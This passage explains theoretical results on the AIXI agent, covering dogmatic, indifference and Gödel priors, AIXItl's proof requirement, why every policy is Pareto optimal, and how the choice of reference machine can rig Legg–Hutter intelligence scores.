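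Leike explains the result by comparing the agent with a policy πₜ that, at step t, ignores everything the agent has seen, explores the whole environment until it is nearly certain how the environment works, and then acts optimally. In an ergodic process with finitely many states, the number of steps this exploration takes does not depend on t. With γₜ = 1/t², a thousand steps of exploration use up half of the remaining discount weight at step 1,000, but only about 1 percent at step 99,000. So in every environment of the class, the value of πₜ approaches the best possible value as t grows.

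Now let π* be the agent's own policy, which is optimal in its mixture, and write V*(ν, h) for the highest value that any policy can attain in ν after h. Then

w(μ | h) · [V*(μ, h) − V(π*, μ, h)] ≤ Σ w(ν | h) · [V*(ν, h) − V(πₜ, ν, h)].

The left side is the agent's shortfall in the true environment, multiplied by that environment's posterior weight. It is at most the agent's average shortfall over the whole class, because no shortfall is negative. That average is at most the average shortfall of πₜ, because π* has the highest value in the mixture. The right side goes to zero as πₜ improves, but the true environment's weight does not, so the agent's shortfall in the true environment goes to zero.

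The argument fails if the horizon stays bounded, because exploration then uses up the same share of the remaining discount weight at every age. A prior over ergodic processes can then lead the agent to expect thousands of steps without reward if it explores. The agent could eventually escape, but with a horizon of 44 steps, the rewards after that would hardly count. Leike notes that a dogmatic prior can keep such an agent from exploring even though no environment in its class contains a permanent trap.

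### Two dogmatic players

Dogmatic priors can also stop two agents from learning to play well against each other. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer showed in 1993 that, under certain conditions, Bayesian players of a repeated game eventually play nearly the best response to each other. Leike shows with an example that this can fail when the players do not know which game they are in.

In each round of matching pennies, two players each show one side of a coin. The first player receives reward 1 if the sides match, and the second receives it if they differ. Suppose the first player repeats heads, heads, tails, while the second always shows heads. The first then wins two rounds in three, and the second wins the rest. Both players keep receiving rewards, so suitable dogmatic priors keep them on these policies forever.

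Both players could do better, and each can tell from the rewards what the other has been doing. The first would win every round by always showing heads, and the second would win every round with tails, tails, heads. They are therefore not in equilibrium, where neither player could gain by changing policy alone. In matching pennies, equilibrium requires both to choose heads or tails at random with equal probability. The example depends on the players not knowing the rules. Matching pennies has no move that leads to hell, so a player who knew the game would give the threat no weight.

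### An agent that stays in its corner

You can watch a small version of the problem in a web browser. *AIXIJS* (Aslanides, 2016) presents software that runs approximations of AIXI and related agents in simple simulated worlds. In the standard set-up, the agent starts in the top left corner of a grid and must find a square that dispenses a reward of 100 with a fixed probability, usually 0.75. Each step elsewhere subtracts 1 from its total reward.

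In the demonstration of a dogmatic prior, the agent begins 99 percent sure that the squares next to it are traps. A trap would give it a reward of −5 per step forever, while waiting in the corner gives −1 per step. The real grid has no traps, but the agent never moves, so it never receives a positive reward or learns that the squares are safe.

The outcome follows from the same arithmetic as the bet on the button. Adding 5 to every reward changes no decision and makes the rewards 0 for a trap, 4 for waiting, and 80 on average for standing on the dispenser. Even if the agent were sure to land on the dispenser whenever there was no trap, moving would be worth only 0.01 × 80 = 0.8 per step, less than the 4 for waiting. Under that assumption, any trap probability above 95 percent would keep it in the corner.

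The software cannot use AIXI's universal mixture, so it uses a small, hand-built class of environments instead. Aslanides, Leike and Hutter point out in *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* that even 6 × 6 grids with two kinds of square have 2³⁶ possible layouts, or about 70 billion. In their simplest class, the agent knows the layout and is unsure only about the dispenser's location, which leaves 100 possibilities on a 10 × 10 grid. The agents also plan only a few steps ahead, by sampling possible futures. Aslanides constructed a special class and prior for the dogmatic agent.

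The demonstration therefore shows how a Bayesian agent can fail to test a belief, but it does not test the theorem about universal machines. In the demonstration, the prior ties the punishment to particular squares, not to any departure from π as in the theorem. The agent also needs no strange reference machine to go wrong, since an ordinary mistaken belief about the neighboring squares is enough to keep it from ever checking them.

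## Are there machines that leave the agent with ties or with no program to run?

A dogmatic prior makes AIXI prefer one policy to all others, but another choice of reference machine leaves it with no preferences at all. Leike and Hutter proved that for any finite lifetime m there is a universal mixture ξ' in which every policy is optimal, and they call the prior behind it the indifference prior. In 2016, Leike added the Gödel prior, which doesn't change AIXI's preferences but stops AIXItl, a computable variant of AIXI, from choosing any action.

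Both results conflict with early expectations for AIXI. Hutter (2000) wrote in *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Probability* that AIXI depends only slightly on the reference machine, and he considered the length of the agent's lifetime the only significant arbitrary choice in the model. The indifference prior connects the two choices because, for any fixed lifetime, a suitable machine makes every decision in that lifetime irrelevant to the agent's expected reward.

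### A machine that scrambles the agent's actions

Suppose the agent has two actions, 0 and 1, and U is an ordinary reference machine. The new machine U' treats the first m bits of its program as a mask s and runs the rest of the program on U. At each of the first m steps, U' takes the exclusive-or of the agent's action and the next mask bit, so a mask bit of 0 leaves the action unchanged and a mask bit of 1 swaps it for the other action. After step m, U' passes all actions on unchanged. U' is universal because it can run any program of U with m zeros in front.

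With m = 2 there are four masks. The table shows how they affect a program p of U that gives reward 1 for action 1 and reward 0 for action 0. Each cell lists the two actions that U receives, followed by the average reward per step.

| Mask | Agent does 00 | Agent does 01 | Agent does 10 | Agent does 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 00: 0 | 01: 0.5 | 10: 0.5 | 11: 1 |
| 01 | 01: 0.5 | 00: 0 | 11: 1 | 10: 0.5 |
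| 10 | 10: 0.5 | 11: 1 | 00: 0 | 01: 0.5 |
| 11 | 11: 1 | 10: 0.5 | 01: 0.5 | 00: 0 |
| Average reward | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Every column contains the same four pairs in a different order. A random program has a 1/4 chance of starting with each mask, so U has a 1/4 chance of receiving each pair of actions, whatever the agent does.

The scrambling does not make p less probable overall. If p is ten bits long, it has weight 1/1024 on U. On U' it becomes four twelve-bit programs, one for each mask. Each has weight 1/4096, so their total weight is still 1/1024.

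The agent cannot overcome the mask by adapting to what it sees. Suppose it takes action 1 first and receives reward 1. If p is the only program under consideration, the agent can infer that the first mask bit is 0. But the second mask bit is still equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the agent has learned nothing about which action will be rewarded at the second step. Even an observation that identified the action U would reward next wouldn't help, because the agent doesn't know which of its own actions the mask will turn into that one.

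### Why the percepts no longer depend on the actions

The proof for any m follows the table. Write a for the agent's first m actions and a ⊕ s for the actions that U receives under mask s. Each mask has probability 2^(−m), so

ξ'(e₁…eₘ ‖ a) = Σₛ 2^(−m) · ξ(e₁…eₘ ‖ a ⊕ s).

For any string b of m bits, exactly one mask turns a into b, namely a ⊕ b. As s runs through all the masks, a ⊕ s therefore runs through all the strings b and reaches each of them once. This gives

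ξ'(e₁…eₘ ‖ a) = 2^(−m) · Σ_b ξ(e₁…eₘ ‖ b),

and the agent's actions no longer appear on the right. The same calculation works for the percepts up to any earlier step. Rewards after step m do not count, so after every history all policies have the same value, and every policy is optimal. ∎

The right side of the last formula is the probability that ξ assigns to the percepts when coin tosses choose the actions. Every policy therefore has the same value in ξ', namely the value of random behavior in ξ.

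For more than two actions, Leike and Hutter replace exclusive-or with addition that wraps around. With three actions numbered 0, 1 and 2, the machine adds a mask number to the action and subtracts 3 if the sum is above 2. All three mask numbers must be equally probable. Because the program consists of bits, the machine can read two bits at a time, use 00, 01 and 10 for the three numbers, and read another two bits whenever it gets 11. Each number then has probability 1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + … = 1/3.

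### Behavior that depends only on tie-breaking

With an indifference prior, every action ties at every step, so the rule for breaking ties determines everything the agent does. Suppose the true environment is the one in the table, where action 1 always gives a reward of 1 and action 0 gives none. Three AIXI agents for the same machine can then get different rewards because they break ties differently. One that favors the lower number gets 0 at every step, one that tosses a coin averages about 0.5 per step, and one that favors the higher number gets 1 at every step.

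A tie-breaking rule can have lasting effects even in an agent with ordinary beliefs. In an example from *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, an agent looks for the lower of two unknown function values, each equally likely to be 1, 2, 3 or 4, and considers only the next value it will see. The two options initially tie, and the rule selects the first. If that value is 2, the agent never tries the other option, whose expected value is 2.5, and never finds out whether its value is 1. This tie ends after one step, whereas a tie under an indifference prior lasts for the agent's whole lifetime.

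A dogmatic prior singles out one policy, so the three-step agent with 128 possible policies needed a different machine to make each one optimal. A single indifference machine with m = 3 makes all 128 optimal at once.

### A machine built for one lifetime

Leike and Hutter point out that their theorem no longer holds if the agent's lifetime grows while the machine stays the same. From step m + 1 on, U' passes actions on unchanged, so a longer-lived agent has real choices to make.

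However, the agent's first m actions remain tied, even if its rewards count forever. U receives every possible string of first actions equally often, so the sum over masks removes these actions from the probabilities of all later percepts too. With a discount rate of 0.9 and m = 44, the values of all policies in ξ' therefore lie within 0.01 of each other at the start.

When the real choices begin, the agent can use the percepts from its first m steps but not its record of its own actions. In the environment that rewards action 1, it may have received a reward after every 1 and none after any 0. But the probabilities in ξ' do not depend on those actions, so this perfect match does not change what the agent expects from action 1 at step m + 1.

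No universal Turing machine can make an agent whose rewards count forever indifferent among all policies. If one did, always doing nothing would be an optimal policy and would therefore count as an AIXI. A trivial program could then compute AIXI, which is impossible.

Every program of U' is also longer than m bits, which Leike and Hutter consider unnatural. Hutter gave 2^65,536 steps as an example of a lifetime that might be long enough for a universal agent. An indifference machine for that lifetime would have no program shorter than 2^65,536 bits. Leike and Hutter compare this with a weakness of sequence prediction. If the program that generates a sequence is longer than m bits, the bound on a predictor's errors does not rule out getting all of the first m symbols wrong.

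### AIXItl and its promised values

The indifference prior affects AIXI itself. Hutter also designed AIXItl, a computable agent meant to do at least as well as any program that is at most l bits long and takes at most t computing steps to choose each action. The obvious method is to run all such programs before each action and use the best one's choice. It is hard to tell which program is best because an algorithm can only approximate a policy's value in ξ from below, and it can't determine how close the approximation is.

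One could instead restrict the mixture to environments that short, fast programs can compute, and plan by exhaustive search. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* considers this and rejects it, because the resulting agent would only be sure to match other agents that plan by exhaustive search, which play chess very badly within any reasonable time.

AIXItl therefore requires each program to print two things at every step: an action, and a number that serves as a lower bound on the program's own value. This number is the promised value. Without a further condition, a worthless program that always printed a promised value of 1 would win every comparison. So AIXItl uses a program p only if there is a proof of the statement VA(p), short for "valid approximation":

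for every step k and every history h up to that step, the value that p promises is at most V(π, ξ, h),

where π is the policy that p computes. In Leike's version, the algorithm works as follows.

1. Go through all proofs of length up to n in some fixed formal system. Whenever one of them proves VA(p) for a program p of at most l bits, add p to the set P of verified programs.
2. At each step of the agent's life, run every program in P on the history so far, for at most t computing steps.
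3. Take the action of the program with the highest promised value.

Suppose P contains two programs, with claimed values of 0.2 and 0.6 after the current history, and a third program outside P has a claimed value of 0.9. AIXItl takes the action of the program with the claimed value of 0.6. The third program may actually be worth 0.9, but there is no proof of that within the permitted length. At the next step AIXItl may switch to the other verified program, so each program must be able to continue from a history that other programs have produced. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* notes that this can be hard, and compares it to taking over a stranger's chess game halfway through.

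AIXItl is too slow to be practical. The computing time for each action is proportional to 2^l · t, and with l = 100 there are more than 10³⁰ programs to consider. Checking the proofs beforehand takes time proportional to n² · 2ⁿ. However, an optimality theorem shows that after every history, AIXItl's value estimate is at least as high as that of any program within the time and length limits that has a short enough proof of validity.

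The theorem covers only programs with a proof of VA(p). *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* acknowledges that VA(p) may be true of a good program without being provable. Leike found a machine on which this happens to every program.

### A search for a contradiction

The formal system in Leike's construction is Peano arithmetic, the standard system for reasoning about the natural numbers. Its axioms cover addition, multiplication and proof by induction. A system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its opposite. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* explains that, by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent system with enough arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. Peano arithmetic includes enough arithmetic for the theorem to apply.

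One can turn consistency into a question about whether a program halts. *A Relatively Small Turing Machine Whose Behavior Is Independent of Set Theory* (Yedidia and Aaronson, 2016) describes a program that derives all the theorems of set theory one after another and halts if it proves 0 = 1. The program runs forever if and only if set theory is consistent, so a consistent set theory cannot prove that the program runs forever. Let q be the program that does the same for Peano arithmetic.

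Such a search does not need a large program. BusyBeaverWiki's *Logical independence* lists a Turing machine for Peano arithmetic that Matthew House built in February 2026. It has 372 states, or rows in its table of instructions. A machine from October 2026 that searches for a contradiction in set theory has 215 states.

Leike's machine U' runs the candidate programs of AIXItl. At step k it first runs q for k steps. If q halts within those k steps, U' prints a promised value of 2. Otherwise it runs the candidate program as U would.

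If Peano arithmetic is consistent, q never halts, and U' produces exactly the same output as U on every input. It is therefore universal. But no program passes the test for P:

1. Suppose q halted after some number of steps. From then on, U' would print a promised value of 2 for every candidate program. No policy has a value above 1, so VA(p) would be false for every p.
2. Peano arithmetic can prove this implication, because it follows from the definition of U' and the upper limit on values.
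3. It can then also prove the reverse form: if VA(p) is true for some p, then q never halts.
4. Now suppose that Peano arithmetic could prove VA(p) for some program p. It could combine this with the third step to prove that q never halts.
5. That would be a proof of its own consistency, which Gödel's theorem rules out. So there is no proof of VA(p) for any p, and P is empty. ∎

The argument holds for any t, l and n, so allowing more computing time, longer programs or longer proofs still leaves P empty and AIXItl with no program to run.

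On U', Peano arithmetic cannot prove the validity of even a program that always chooses the same action and reports a value of 0. On an ordinary machine the proof is short, because no value is negative. On U' the reported value would change to 2 if q ever halted, and Peano arithmetic cannot rule that out.

The difficulty comes from the words "for every step k" in VA(p). For any particular k, Peano arithmetic can prove that q does not halt within k steps by reproducing a finite computation, so it can also prove that U and U' agree at step k. But it cannot prove the single statement that they agree at all steps. A version of AIXItl that required proofs only about the current step would avoid this obstacle.

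### Ways around the missing proofs

A stronger formal system also solves the problem for this machine. Ordinary set theory proves that Peano arithmetic is consistent, and therefore that q never halts. But a new machine can replace q with a search for a contradiction in set theory. If set theory is consistent, neither it nor Peano arithmetic can prove that this search runs forever, so the problem returns for both systems. Leike's result covers every formal system that cannot prove its own consistency, as long as the machine is chosen after the system.

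If Peano arithmetic were inconsistent, AIXItl would have the opposite problem. An inconsistent system proves every statement, so for large enough n, P would include programs with absurdly high promised values.

The simplest remedy is to give AIXItl the plain description of U, which lets it find verified programs. Running the candidates on a separate ordinary machine would also work. U and U' compute the same thing and give every environment the same weight, so the problem with the Gödel prior is not in its weights, despite its name. AIXI depends only on the weights, so it acts the same with either machine.

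The construction contradicts Hutter's 2000 claim that AIXItl's behavior converges to AIXI's as t and l grow. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* justifies this claim on the grounds that some programs compute better and better lower bounds on the highest possible value, and that these bounds are provably valid. On U' their validity can no longer be proved, and raising t and l does not bring AIXItl any closer to AIXI.

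Leike concludes that AIXItl is needlessly complicated. A simpler approach is to run the algorithm that approximates a nearly optimal AIXI, stop it after a fixed amount of computation and use its latest answer. The resulting agent is computable, needs no proofs and does approach AIXI as the computing time grows, up to the small permitted error. The Gödel prior does not affect it, but it still inherits any biases the reference machine gives AIXI.

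### Which agent each machine disables

The two constructions rest on different assumptions and affect the two agents differently.

| | Indifference prior | Gödel prior |
|---|---|---|
| What it assumes | A finite lifetime, fixed before the machine | A consistent formal system, fixed before the machine |
| Weights of environments | Spread equally over all masks | The same as on the original machine |
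| Effect on AIXI | Every policy is optimal | None |
| Effect on AIXItl | Promised values no longer reflect the quality of actions | No program is available |

Under an indifference prior, all policies have the same true value, but AIXItl does not simply face ties, because programs can differ in how close their provable lower bounds come to that value. If the value is 0.5, AIXItl chooses a program with a bound of 0.49 over one with a bound of 0.3, whatever actions the two output. It therefore follows the program with the highest bound, even though its actions cannot change the true value.

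## Why is every policy Pareto optimal?

AIXI is Pareto optimal with any reference machine, even one that produces a dogmatic or indifference prior. This counted in AIXI's favor for more than a decade, until Leike and Hutter proved that every other policy is Pareto optimal too, including one that does nothing.

A policy σ dominates a policy π in a class M of environments if σ has at least as high a value as π in every environment in M and a higher value in at least one. A policy is Pareto optimal in M if no policy dominates it.

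Suppose M contains two environments and there are only three policies. The first has values 0.9 and 0.2 in the two environments, the second 0.5 and 0.5, and the third 0.4 and 0.5. The second policy dominates the third. Neither of the first two dominates the other, so both are Pareto optimal.

### Why AIXI has the property

No policy is best in every environment. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* shows this with a pair of opposite heaven-and-hell environments, like those in the mixing lemma example. An agent earns nothing in one of them, whatever it does first.

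An agent that does not know its environment can therefore only meet a weaker standard. In *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures*, Hutter (2002) proved that the Bayesian agent is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. The proof holds for any countable class of environments and any positive weights.

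The proof is short. Let π* be optimal in the mixture ξ, and suppose that σ dominates π*. Because values in a mixture are weighted averages,

V(σ, ξ) = Σ w(ν) · V(σ, ν) > Σ w(ν) · V(π*, ν) = V(π*, ξ).

The inequality is strict because σ does better in at least one environment and every environment has positive weight. But no policy has a higher value in ξ than π*, so σ cannot exist. ∎

Hutter called Pareto optimality a necessary condition for an agent that aims to be optimal. He also pointed out that switching policies may be worthwhile if the new policy does much better in many environments and only slightly worse in a few others. The new policy does not dominate the old one, so the old one can still be Pareto optimal. His stricter variant, balanced Pareto optimality, uses the prior to weigh gains against losses.

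### The buddy environment

According to a 2015 theorem, every policy is Pareto optimal in any class that contains all of AIXI's environments. The proof begins by assuming that some policy σ dominates a policy π.

The two policies must act differently at some history consistent with π, or their values would be equal in every environment. Let h' be a shortest such history, and let k be the step at which the actions differ. The policies agree at every earlier point of h', so h' is consistent with both. Some discount weight must also remain at step k, so Γₖ > 0. Otherwise the policies would differ only after rewards stop counting, and their values would again be equal in every environment.

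Now define an environment μ as follows.

- In the first k − 1 steps, μ gives the percepts in h', whatever the agent does.
- If the agent takes the action π(h') at step k, μ gives reward 1 from that step on, forever.
- If the agent takes any other action at step k, μ gives reward 0 from that step on, forever.

Leike and Hutter call μ a buddy environment because it rewards π and punishes its rival. In μ, both policies produce the history h' and earn the same rewards up to step k − 1. Then π goes to heaven and σ goes to hell. The difference in their values is the share of the discount weight that is left:

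V(π, μ) − V(σ, μ) = Γₖ/Γ₁ > 0.

So σ does worse than π in μ. Since μ is in the class, σ does not dominate π after all. ∎

Rivals that depart from π at different histories require different buddies. One buddy for each history consistent with π is enough to ensure that no rival Pareto dominates π. The heaven-and-hell pair in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* consists of two buddies with k = 1, where the agent's first action is decisive.

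### Why the policy need not be computable

The dogmatic prior theorem requires a computable policy because the punishing environment must compute the policy's action at every step. A buddy environment's program contains a finite list of percepts and the single action π(h'). It never runs π, so π need not be computable.

Suppose π is AIXI, which no program computes, and there are ten possible actions. For the history h', we can write ten programs that each replay the percepts in h' and then reward a different action. We may not be able to tell which action AIXI would take, but all ten programs define environments in the class, so the class includes the one that rewards AIXI's action.

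### Doing nothing against a sensible policy

Suppose π always does nothing, and σ is a sensible policy that waits for two steps, then pulls a lever at step 3 if it received a reward of 0.5 at each of them. The two policies first differ after a history of two idle actions, each followed by a reward of 0.5.

The buddy environment for "do nothing" gives a reward of 0.5 at each of the first two steps. If the agent is idle at step 3, it then receives 1 forever, and otherwise it receives 0 forever. With a discount rate of 0.9, the first step has 10 percent of the total weight, the second has 9 percent, and all later steps together have 81 percent. The values are

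- 0.05 + 0.045 + 0.81 = 0.905 for doing nothing;
- 0.05 + 0.045 + 0 = 0.095 for the sensible policy.

The difference is 0.81, which is Γ₃/Γ₁ = 0.9².

The sensible policy may do far better in a million other environments, but it still does not dominate doing nothing, because even a tiny disadvantage in one environment rules out dominance. If the policies first differed at step 100, the difference in the buddy environment would be 0.9⁹⁹, or about 0.00003, and the conclusion would be the same.

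### No bad machine is needed

Every policy would be Pareto optimal even with an ideal reference machine, if one existed, so this theorem is not another effect of a bad choice of machine. The definition of Pareto optimality compares values in single environments, and neither the definition nor the proof uses the prior weights. In the example, "do nothing" would still be Pareto optimal even if the buddy had a prior weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰.

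Although every policy is Pareto optimal, policies can differ greatly in value, both in a given environment and on average under a prior. Pareto optimality does not depend on how large these differences are or how many environments favor each policy.

Hutter's theorem already proves that AIXI is Pareto optimal with either a sensible prior or a dogmatic prior for doing nothing, because both priors give every environment a positive weight. Proving that an agent is Pareto optimal therefore doesn't rule out that its prior has trapped it in a useless policy.

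For an agent with a finite lifetime, the indifference prior gives a second proof that every policy is Pareto optimal. Under that prior, every policy is optimal in the mixture, and by Hutter's theorem any policy that is optimal in such a mixture is Pareto optimal. The proof uses the indifference prior, but its conclusion holds whatever prior the agent actually has. This second proof fails when rewards count forever, because no machine then makes every policy optimal. The proof with buddy environments covers both cases.

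Some recent papers still cite Pareto optimality in AIXI's favor. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* lists it among AIXI's "nice optimality results", and *Quantum AIXI* (2025) also describes AIXI as Pareto optimal. AIXI is Pareto optimal, but so is an agent that stays idle forever. Genewein and colleagues instead call AIXI optimal because no other agent has a higher expected reward under the universal prior. This distinguishes AIXI from most other policies, but which policy has the highest expected reward depends on the reference machine.

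### Policies that choose at random

The 2015 proof is for deterministic policies. In 2016, Leike extended the theorem to policies that assign probabilities to actions. If two such policies, π and σ, differ at a history h', some action α is more probable under π than under σ, because each policy's probabilities add up to 1. The buddy environment then rewards α.

Let h' be a shortest history at which the policies differ, among those that π can produce. Write p for the probability that π takes the earlier actions in h' when it receives the percepts in h'. This probability is the same for σ, because the two policies agree up to that point. The difference in value is

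V(π, μ) − V(σ, μ) = p · [π(α | h') − σ(α | h')] · Γₖ/Γ₁,

where π(α | h') is the probability that π takes α after h'.

For this formula to hold, the buddy must also check the agent's earlier actions and give reward 0 from step k on if they differ from those in h'. Leike's definition of the environment omits this check. The omission makes no difference if the two policies are deterministic, because both then take the actions in h', but it can matter for random policies.

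Suppose π tosses a fair coin at every step to choose between waiting and pulling a lever. σ does the same except at step 3, where it waits with probability 0.1 if it has waited twice, 0.9 if it has pulled the lever twice, and 0.5 otherwise. Overall, both policies have a 50 percent chance of waiting at step 3, so a buddy whose rewards depended only on this action would give them equal values. A buddy that rewards waiting at step 3 only after two earlier waits gives π an advantage of 0.25 × 0.4 × 0.81 = 0.081.

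### How small can the class be?

The theorem does not need all of AIXI's class. Leike's version requires only the environments whose probabilities are computable and add up to 1.

Leike and Hutter note that even much smaller classes are enough, because each buddy is a partially observable Markov decision process with finitely many states. The agent sees the percept each state produces but not the state itself. For example, if the replayed percepts all look the same, the agent cannot tell from the latest one how close it is to the decisive step. A buddy whose decisive action comes at step k needs k + 2 states: a starting state, k − 1 states for the replay, and one each for heaven and hell. The buddy for doing nothing in the example above has five states.

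For a short lifetime, a few environments can be enough to make every policy Pareto optimal. The three-step agent described earlier has two actions, two possible percepts and 128 possible policies. Suppose one percept carries reward 0 and the other reward 1. A buddy replays one of the seven strings of zero, one or two percepts and then rewards one of the two actions, so there are 14 buddies. Any two policies first differ after one of the seven strings, and for each policy, one of the buddies that replay that string gives it a higher value than the other policy. All 128 policies are therefore Pareto optimal in this class of 14 environments, and adding more environments cannot change that.

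### Which restrictions make the criterion informative?

Every policy can still be Pareto optimal after traps are removed from the class. At a discount rate of 0.9, the next seven steps carry about 52 percent of the remaining weight. A buddy environment can therefore give reward 1 for seven steps if the agent follows the policy, or reward 0 for seven steps if it deviates, and then return the agent to the starting state. Even if a rival policy does as well as possible from then on, it cannot make up the difference. This environment has no traps, because the agent can get from every state to every other.

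Every policy is still Pareto optimal when the class is restricted to sequence prediction, where the agent's guesses do not affect what it sees. Suppose one policy always guesses 1, and a rival first guesses 0 after seeing some string of bits. In the sequence that begins with this string and continues with 1s forever, the two policies earn the same rewards until the string ends. After that, the first policy gets every bit right and the rival gets at least one wrong, so the rival does not dominate it in the class of all computable sequences. For any other policy, the buddy continues the string with that policy's own guesses for long enough that the rival cannot make up for its mistake on later bits.

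Pareto optimality rules out a policy only if another policy does at least as well in every environment of the class. The class must therefore lack the environments that would reward the policy's mistakes. Suppose it contains only two bandits. In the first, arm A gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.95 and arm B with probability 0.05. In the second, the probabilities are swapped. The agent pulls twice, starting with A, and value is the average reward per pull.

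| Policy after the first pull of A | Value if A is the better arm | Value if B is the better arm |
|---|---|---|
| Switch after a reward, stay after no reward | 0.5225 | 0.0725 |
| Stay after a reward, switch after no reward | 0.9275 | 0.4775 |
| Always stay with A | 0.95 | 0.05 |

The second policy dominates the first because in both bandits a reward from A is evidence that A is the better arm. For the first policy not to be dominated, the class would need an environment where an arm tends to stop giving rewards once it has given one. Unlike this class of two bandits, AIXI's class contains such environments.

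The policy that always pulls A is still Pareto optimal here. No other policy achieves 0.95 in the first bandit, so none dominates it. Even in this small class, the criterion allows an agent that ignores its rewards and keeps pulling the same arm, though it rules out one that draws the wrong conclusion from them.

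## Can a chosen machine give a policy any intelligence score?

Pareto optimality cannot distinguish AIXI from an idle agent, because it ignores how probable each environment is. The Legg–Hutter intelligence score takes these probabilities into account. It averages a policy's value over all environments, using the weights of a universal prior:

Υ_ξ(π) = Σ w(ν) · V(π, ν).

The weights depend on the reference machine. A suitable choice of machine can bring any policy's score as close as we like to any number from 0 to 1. It can also reverse the order of any two deterministic policies that at some point act differently after the same history while rewards still count.

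### What the score measures

In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Legg and Hutter set out to formalize the idea that an intelligent agent can achieve its goals in many different environments. Their original score sums an agent's expected total reward over all computable environments, weighting each environment ν by 2^(−K(ν)). They wanted a single definition of intelligence, and each discount rate would give a different one, so they left out discounting and admitted only environments whose total reward never exceeds 1. But they left the reference machine, which determines K, as a free parameter. The formula above is Leike and Hutter's version, which covers all lower semicomputable environments and puts the discounting into the value.

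The score favors breadth. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, the chess computer Deep Blue scores very low because chess has a small weight and Deep Blue can do nothing else. A simple learner that keeps a table of which actions led to reward after which observations scores higher because it does fairly well in many environments.

Since values in a mixture are weighted averages, the sum in the definition equals V(π, ξ), the starting value of π in the universal mixture. No policy has a higher value in ξ than AIXI, so AIXI has the highest score, provided that the same machine supplies both AIXI's prior and the score's weights. Genewein and colleagues still present the score as a formal definition of machine intelligence, with AIXI as its upper bound by definition.

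Every policy has value 1 in heaven and 0 in hell, so every score is at least w(heaven) and at most 1 − w(hell). If both weights are 1/16, all scores lie between 0.0625 and 0.9375. A policy that minimizes expected reward in ξ gets the lowest score. Leike and Hutter call this policy AIXI's twin sister and point out that scoring very low is as hard as scoring very high, because replacing each reward r with 1 − r turns one task into the other.

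The highest score is also the same thing as balanced Pareto optimality. A policy π has this property if, for every rival σ,

Σ w(ν) · [V(π, ν) − V(σ, ν)] ≥ 0.

Here, gains in some environments can offset losses in others. The sum equals Υ_ξ(π) − Υ_ξ(σ), so the condition holds exactly when no other policy has a higher score than π. Hutter's theorem that AIXI is balanced Pareto optimal therefore depends on the machine just as the score does.

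### Warnings before 2015

Legg and Hutter acknowledged in 2007 that changing the machine can change which of two agents scores higher. The change alters each environment's weight by at most a constant factor, but even a small factor can reverse the ranking. Suppose that only two environments matter, and that one agent has value 0.9 in the first and 0.1 in the second, while the other agent has the reverse. If the shortest programs for the environments are 2 and 3 bits long, the weights are 1/4 and 1/8, and the first agent leads by 0.2375 to 0.1375. On a machine where the lengths are 3 and 2 bits, the two scores are swapped.

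They expected such effects to be minor for highly intelligent agents as long as the machine was simple, and they suggested limiting its complexity. But in the same list of properties, they described their measure as independent of any subjective criteria.

In 2009, Hibbard proved in *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence* that some constraint on the machine is necessary. For any computable environment μ and any ε > 0, there is a machine on which the score of every agent π lies between V(π, μ)/2 and V(π, μ)/2 + ε. The machine treats the one-bit program "1" as a program for μ. If a program starts with n + 1 zeros, the machine runs the rest of it on an ordinary universal machine. All other programs run forever without a result. The environment μ then has weight 1/2, and all other environments together have weight at most 2^(−n−1).

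With n = 7, the other environments have a total weight of at most 1/256, or about 0.004. Suppose μ is a game of chess in which Deep Blue has value 0.9 and the table-based learner has value 0.1. Deep Blue then scores at least 0.45 and the learner at most 0.054, the reverse of their order in the 2007 paper.

In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) tried to turn the score into a practical test and cited this result as the worst case. They expected AIXI to score high on every machine if it could train on sample environments before the test.

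In *Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence*, Alexander and Hutter (2021) suggest that the score's dependence on the machine could be an advantage, since there are many kinds of intelligence. For example, a machine on which chess environments have the shortest programs would measure chess ability. But this gives up the single definition that Legg and Hutter wanted, because a score then has no meaning until someone names the machine.

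### An AIXI with almost the lowest score

Leike and Hutter proved three corollaries about the score. The first uses one machine for the agent's prior and another for the score's weights. For any universal mixture ξ and any ε > 0, there is a universal mixture ξ' such that every AIXI for ξ' has a score Υ_ξ less than ε above the minimum.

The proof starts from the policy that minimizes expected reward in ξ. A computable policy π that copies enough of this policy's first actions from a table scores less than ε/2 above the minimum. A dogmatic prior can in turn make AIXI match π's value to within ε/2 in every environment, including ξ, so AIXI's score is less than ε above the minimum. ∎

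Suppose scores under ξ range from 0.1 to 0.9, the discount rate is 0.9 and ε = 0.02. A 44-step table is then long enough, and the resulting AIXI scores less than 0.12. For at least 44 steps, it acts just like an agent trying to get as little reward as possible. Under Υ_ξ', which uses this AIXI's own machine, it would have the highest possible score.

The training that Legg and Veness had in mind would not necessarily help this agent. If the agent trains by interacting with sample environments, a dogmatic prior can also determine its actions during training, because one can set the prior's threshold low enough to cover any given finite number of steps.

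### A measure rigged against one AIXI

The second corollary keeps the agent fixed and changes the intelligence measure. For any AIXI with a prior from ξ and any ε > 0, there is a universal mixture ξ' under which this AIXI scores at most ε, while the highest score is at least 1 − ε.

Let a₁ be the first action that AIXI takes. Define an environment ν in which a₁ leads to hell and every other first action leads to heaven, and let

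ξ' = (1 − ε)ν + εξ.

AIXI has value 0 in ν, so its score is at most ε. Any policy that starts with a different action has value 1 in ν, so its score is at least 1 − ε. ∎

With ε = 0.001, every policy that starts differently from AIXI scores at least 0.998 higher than AIXI, even if all its later actions are bad. Like a buddy environment, ν is computable even though AIXI is not.

This corollary holds only for a deterministic AIXI. Suppose AIXI has two actions, which tie at the first step, and tosses a fair coin to choose between them. It then goes to heaven half the time and scores about 0.5.

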